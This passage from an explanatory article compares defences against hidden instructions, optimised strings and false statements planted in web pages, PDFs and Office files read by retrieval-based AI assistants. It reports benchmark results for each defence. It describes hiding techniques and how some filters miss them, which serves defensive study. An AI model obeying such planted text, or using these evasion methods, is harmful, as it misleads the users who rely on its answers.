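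Rewriting a document is meant to break the attack sequence, which depends on its exact tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that rewriting takes a lot of computation and slows the application down. Developers could avoid most of the delay by rewriting each document once, before indexing it.

They also warn that the hidden string could cause the rewriting model to change the crucial information. This risk may be fairly small for a string tuned for question answering, because almost half of the strings stopped working when the team changed only the template. A more serious problem is that a good rewriter preserves meaning, so it would keep a false claim written in ordinary language.

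In their longer 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues found the defences available at the time ineffective. That result does not cover the document-checking tools described below, which date from 2025 and 2026.

### Filters that read the extracted text

A perplexity filter is a natural defence against optimised strings, because language models assign them low probability. According to *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* (ICLR 2026), even a trivial perplexity filter can reach an AUC of at least 0.9 against passages from earlier attacks on RAG. This means it rates a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random ordinary one at least 90% of the time.

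Zhang and colleagues' strings may be harder to detect because each one is only a small part of its chunk. As an illustration, if ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and a 30-token string has a perplexity of 20,000 on its own, a 500-token chunk containing the string has an overall perplexity of only about 30. A filter could check short stretches of text instead, but it would probably raise more false alarms, because installation guides are full of commands, file paths and web addresses that also look improbable.

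The DirtyRAG attack uses a language model to write fluent passages, and the paper reports that they withstand standard defences.

Other filters look for instructions. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested one of these, Meta's PromptGuard classifier, on text extracted from PDFs with hidden instructions, and it caught 25% of the poisoned files. Their own detector, which also used evidence from the PDF's structure, caught 971 of 973 poisoned files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones.

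The detector would probably do worse in practice, because all the files were synthetic and most were variations on attacks in its training data. When the researchers tested it on an unfamiliar type of attack, which spelled out the message as an acrostic, it gave the poisoned file a higher score than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

A plain false statement about a download link is neither improbable nor an instruction, so both kinds of filter would usually miss it.

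### Cleaning web pages before indexing them

Guo and Wei tested three defences on their 6,200 pages:

- **Sanitizing** removes hidden and off-screen elements and risky attributes from the HTML, but keeps visible text.
- **Normalizing** converts unusual Unicode characters to standard ones and removes invisible control characters.
- **Requiring citations** means that the model must cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer. The application regenerates any sentence without a citation.

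The table shows how often the models followed a planted instruction.

| Hiding place | No defence | Sanitized | Normalized | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stretches of text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
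| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitizing and normalizing work against text hidden in different ways. Sanitizing cut the attack success rate for hidden stretches of text by almost two-thirds but had practically no effect on zero-width characters, because they are part of the text, not the markup. Normalizing worked on zero-width characters but had little effect on hidden stretches of text. Neither did much about ARIA labels.

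The citation requirement probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement. If an application achieved the lower of the sanitized and normalized attack success rates for every hiding place, the average would be about 10%, twice the rate with all three defences. About half of the test pages were variants with visible instructions, which a sanitizer is supposed to leave alone. Guo and Wei found that requiring citations reduced the success of visible instructions by 78%.

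But this defence may not work against false statements, because a model that repeats a planted sentence can correctly cite the passage that contains it. An application could also check that every link in an answer appears exactly in the cited passage. This might catch an optimised string that contains only pieces of the false link, but an attacker could get around the check by including the whole link.

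Sanitizing and normalizing have little effect on the system's speed or on how many questions it can answer. Sanitizing added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of 1,005 milliseconds, and normalizing added 5. Using both reduced the share of questions that the system could answer by about two percentage points. Guo and Wei give no separate response time for the citation requirement, which sometimes makes the model write a sentence twice.

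The defences also remained effective when the attackers changed their wording. On 2,350 real blog, documentation and forum pages, the attacks' success rate rose from 4.3% to 5.4% with all three defences and from 22.7% to 28.9% without any, a similar proportional increase. However, these attackers did not tailor their instructions to the system's prompt. The benchmark also did not include optimised strings, so it does not directly measure how well the defences work against the 2024 attack.

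### Why the order of the steps matters

In the ColossalAI attack, the string follows the language name on the opening line of a Markdown code block. An HTML sanitizer that runs on the raw Markdown file will miss the string, because it contains no hidden element or risky attribute and is ordinary text in a format the sanitizer was not designed for. The parser then extracts the string with everything else.

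If the application instead renders the Markdown first and keeps only the text displayed on the page, the string disappears and the installation commands remain. Keeping the rendered HTML is not enough, because some renderers may store the string in an attribute.

A simpler fix for this one hiding place would be to delete everything after the language name. These predictions follow from Zhang and colleagues' description of how the file renders. Guo and Wei did not test this hiding place, but in their benchmark, 31% of the attacks that still succeeded after the defences used zero-width or lookalike characters in code blocks, which normalizing can miss.

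### What an application loses by removing hidden text

Much hidden text is useful, so an application that removes all of it will answer some legitimate questions worse. Alt text may be the only description of a diagram that a text-only model receives, and many help pages keep their answers in sections that stay collapsed until a reader clicks on them. In Li's sample of real Office files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 6% of spreadsheets had a hidden sheet.

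An alternative to removing hidden text is to keep it and label it as hidden. The model could then use an answer from a collapsed section of a page while treating an unexpected download link with suspicion. However, this relies on the model to judge each case correctly.

Removing too much text can also lead to a false answer. Li made a pump manual whose footer gave a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Some extractors read only the main body of a Word file, so the model never received the limit. Four of the eight assistants and coding agents that Li tested left the limit out in all ten trials.

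### Giving the model what a person sees

A more general defence is to compare the extracted text with the rendered page, or to use the rendered page instead. *PhantomLint* makes this comparison for both HTML and PDF files. The tool first looks for passages that resemble a short list of typical injected instructions. It then makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should be and reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR). If the suspicious words are missing from the image, the tool reports them as hidden.

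The tool found the hidden instruction in all 26 synthetic test files, including ten HTML pages, and in all 113 real documents that contained one. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers. The result on real documents somewhat overstates how well the tool detects hidden instructions, because many of those documents were found by searching the web for phrases much like those on the tool's list. An optimised string or a plain false statement would probably not resemble any phrase on the list, so the tool would never check whether it was visible.

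Checking the whole document would avoid this weakness but would take longer. Even when checking selectively, PhantomLint averaged 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop.

Liu and Ming found that filters in existing products cover only some ways of hiding text in a PDF. OpenDataLoader, a text extractor with built-in protection against hidden prompts, blocked three of their 11 hidden-text techniques, including nearly invisible font sizes. It let through white, transparent and off-page text. Kimi K2.6 usually ignored a hidden paragraph, but a few hidden characters at the end of a visible code could still fool it. Neither product blocked attacks that use mismatched mapping tables, which involve no hidden text.

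Reading images of the pages solves all of these problems if the service does it every time. None of Liu and Ming's 25 techniques worked on Gemini's chat website when the PDF had 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 of them worked at 120 pages. The website had apparently switched to text extraction, and it gave users no sign of this.

Processing time is the likely reason for such a switch. Liu and Ming's baseline, which renders a PDF and reads it with OCR, took more than 20 seconds per file on average. They built a scanner that instead looks for suspicious structures in the file and takes less than 0.3 seconds. It detected all 25 of the techniques they had written its rules for. On seven samples from another team's toolkit, it detected five and missed the two that hid text in metadata and in zero-width characters.

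The scanner is better for choosing files to review than for blocking them. It gave a high-confidence warning about the fonts in 6.8% of ordinary academic papers. Liu and Ming checked 30 of these warnings by hand and found no attacks, only fonts that common typesetting software produces. Under 0.5% of files triggered warnings about hidden text.

### Reconstructing the visible document

Li's work on Office files shows why it is better to fix the input than to rely on the model. After extraction, the model has no basis for distrusting a false statement that was hidden in the document. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 text extracted from four attack documents, and all three gave the attacker's answer in every trial. They always answered correctly when given text from clean versions of the documents.

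One of these attacks hid no text, so a defence that only removes hidden text would not stop it. A spreadsheet cell contained 1,000,000, but its number format made Excel display $1,000. Most extractors read the stored number, and seven of the eight assistants and agents reported the wrong total in at least nine of ten trials.

Some systems avoided some of the attacks by checking more than the extracted text. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the Office file and inspected its parts, and the study's five attacks succeeded in only 24% of trials with Claude Code and 22% with Antigravity. The attacks succeeded in 86% of trials with GitHub Copilot CLI and 82% with Codex, which relied on standard extraction. Li also tested four models within Notion, an application for notes and documents. Grok 4.6 resisted every attack because it looked at the rendered document as well as the extracted text,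 while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only the text and failed every time.

Li's own defence, Prism, does this systematically. It uses the rules of the Office format to work out which text is visible and how each number appears, and it passes only the result to the model. This takes about half a millisecond per file. The rules do not fully determine where items such as floating text boxes appear, so Prism handles these by rendering the file with two programs, having a vision model read the images and flagging any disagreement. This step takes about 12 seconds, and about 21% of Word documents and nearly all presentations would need it.

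Li tested the fast step on 28 more attack documents. The three models gave the wrong answer all 84 times when they received ordinary extracted text, and never when they received Prism's version. Prism wrongly flagged 5 of 193 harmless files. Text in a 0.5-point font got past the fast step, and Li has not yet tested whether the image-reading step would exclude it.

Prism filters text by whether it is visible, not by its wording, so it does not need to recognise an attack. The same approach should therefore work against hidden optimised strings, although Li tested only misleading content. It would not remove a false statement that is visible on the page.

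The table compares the defences against text that an attacker has hidden. "Tested" means at least one experiment above supports the entry, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the defence works.

| Defence | Optimised string | Instruction | Plain false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing users the extracted text | Helps attentive users (inferred) | Helps attentive users (inferred) | Little help (inferred) |
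| Rewriting content with a model | Probably helps (inferred) | Uncertain (inferred) | Little help (inferred) |
| Filtering improbable text | Helps (tested on earlier RAG attacks) | Little help (inferred) | Little help (tested on fluent passages) |
| Filtering instructions in extracted text | Little help (inferred) | Caught 25% in PDFs (tested) | Little help (inferred) |
| Sanitizing and normalizing web pages | Helps for some hiding places (inferred) | Helps for some hiding places (tested) | Helps for some hiding places (inferred) |
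| Requiring citations | Uncertain (inferred) | Helps (tested) | Little help (inferred) |
| PhantomLint | Little help (inferred) | Very effective (tested) | Little help (inferred) |
| Giving the model only what the document displays | Very effective (inferred) | Very effective (inferred) | Very effective (tested on Office files and shorter PDFs) |
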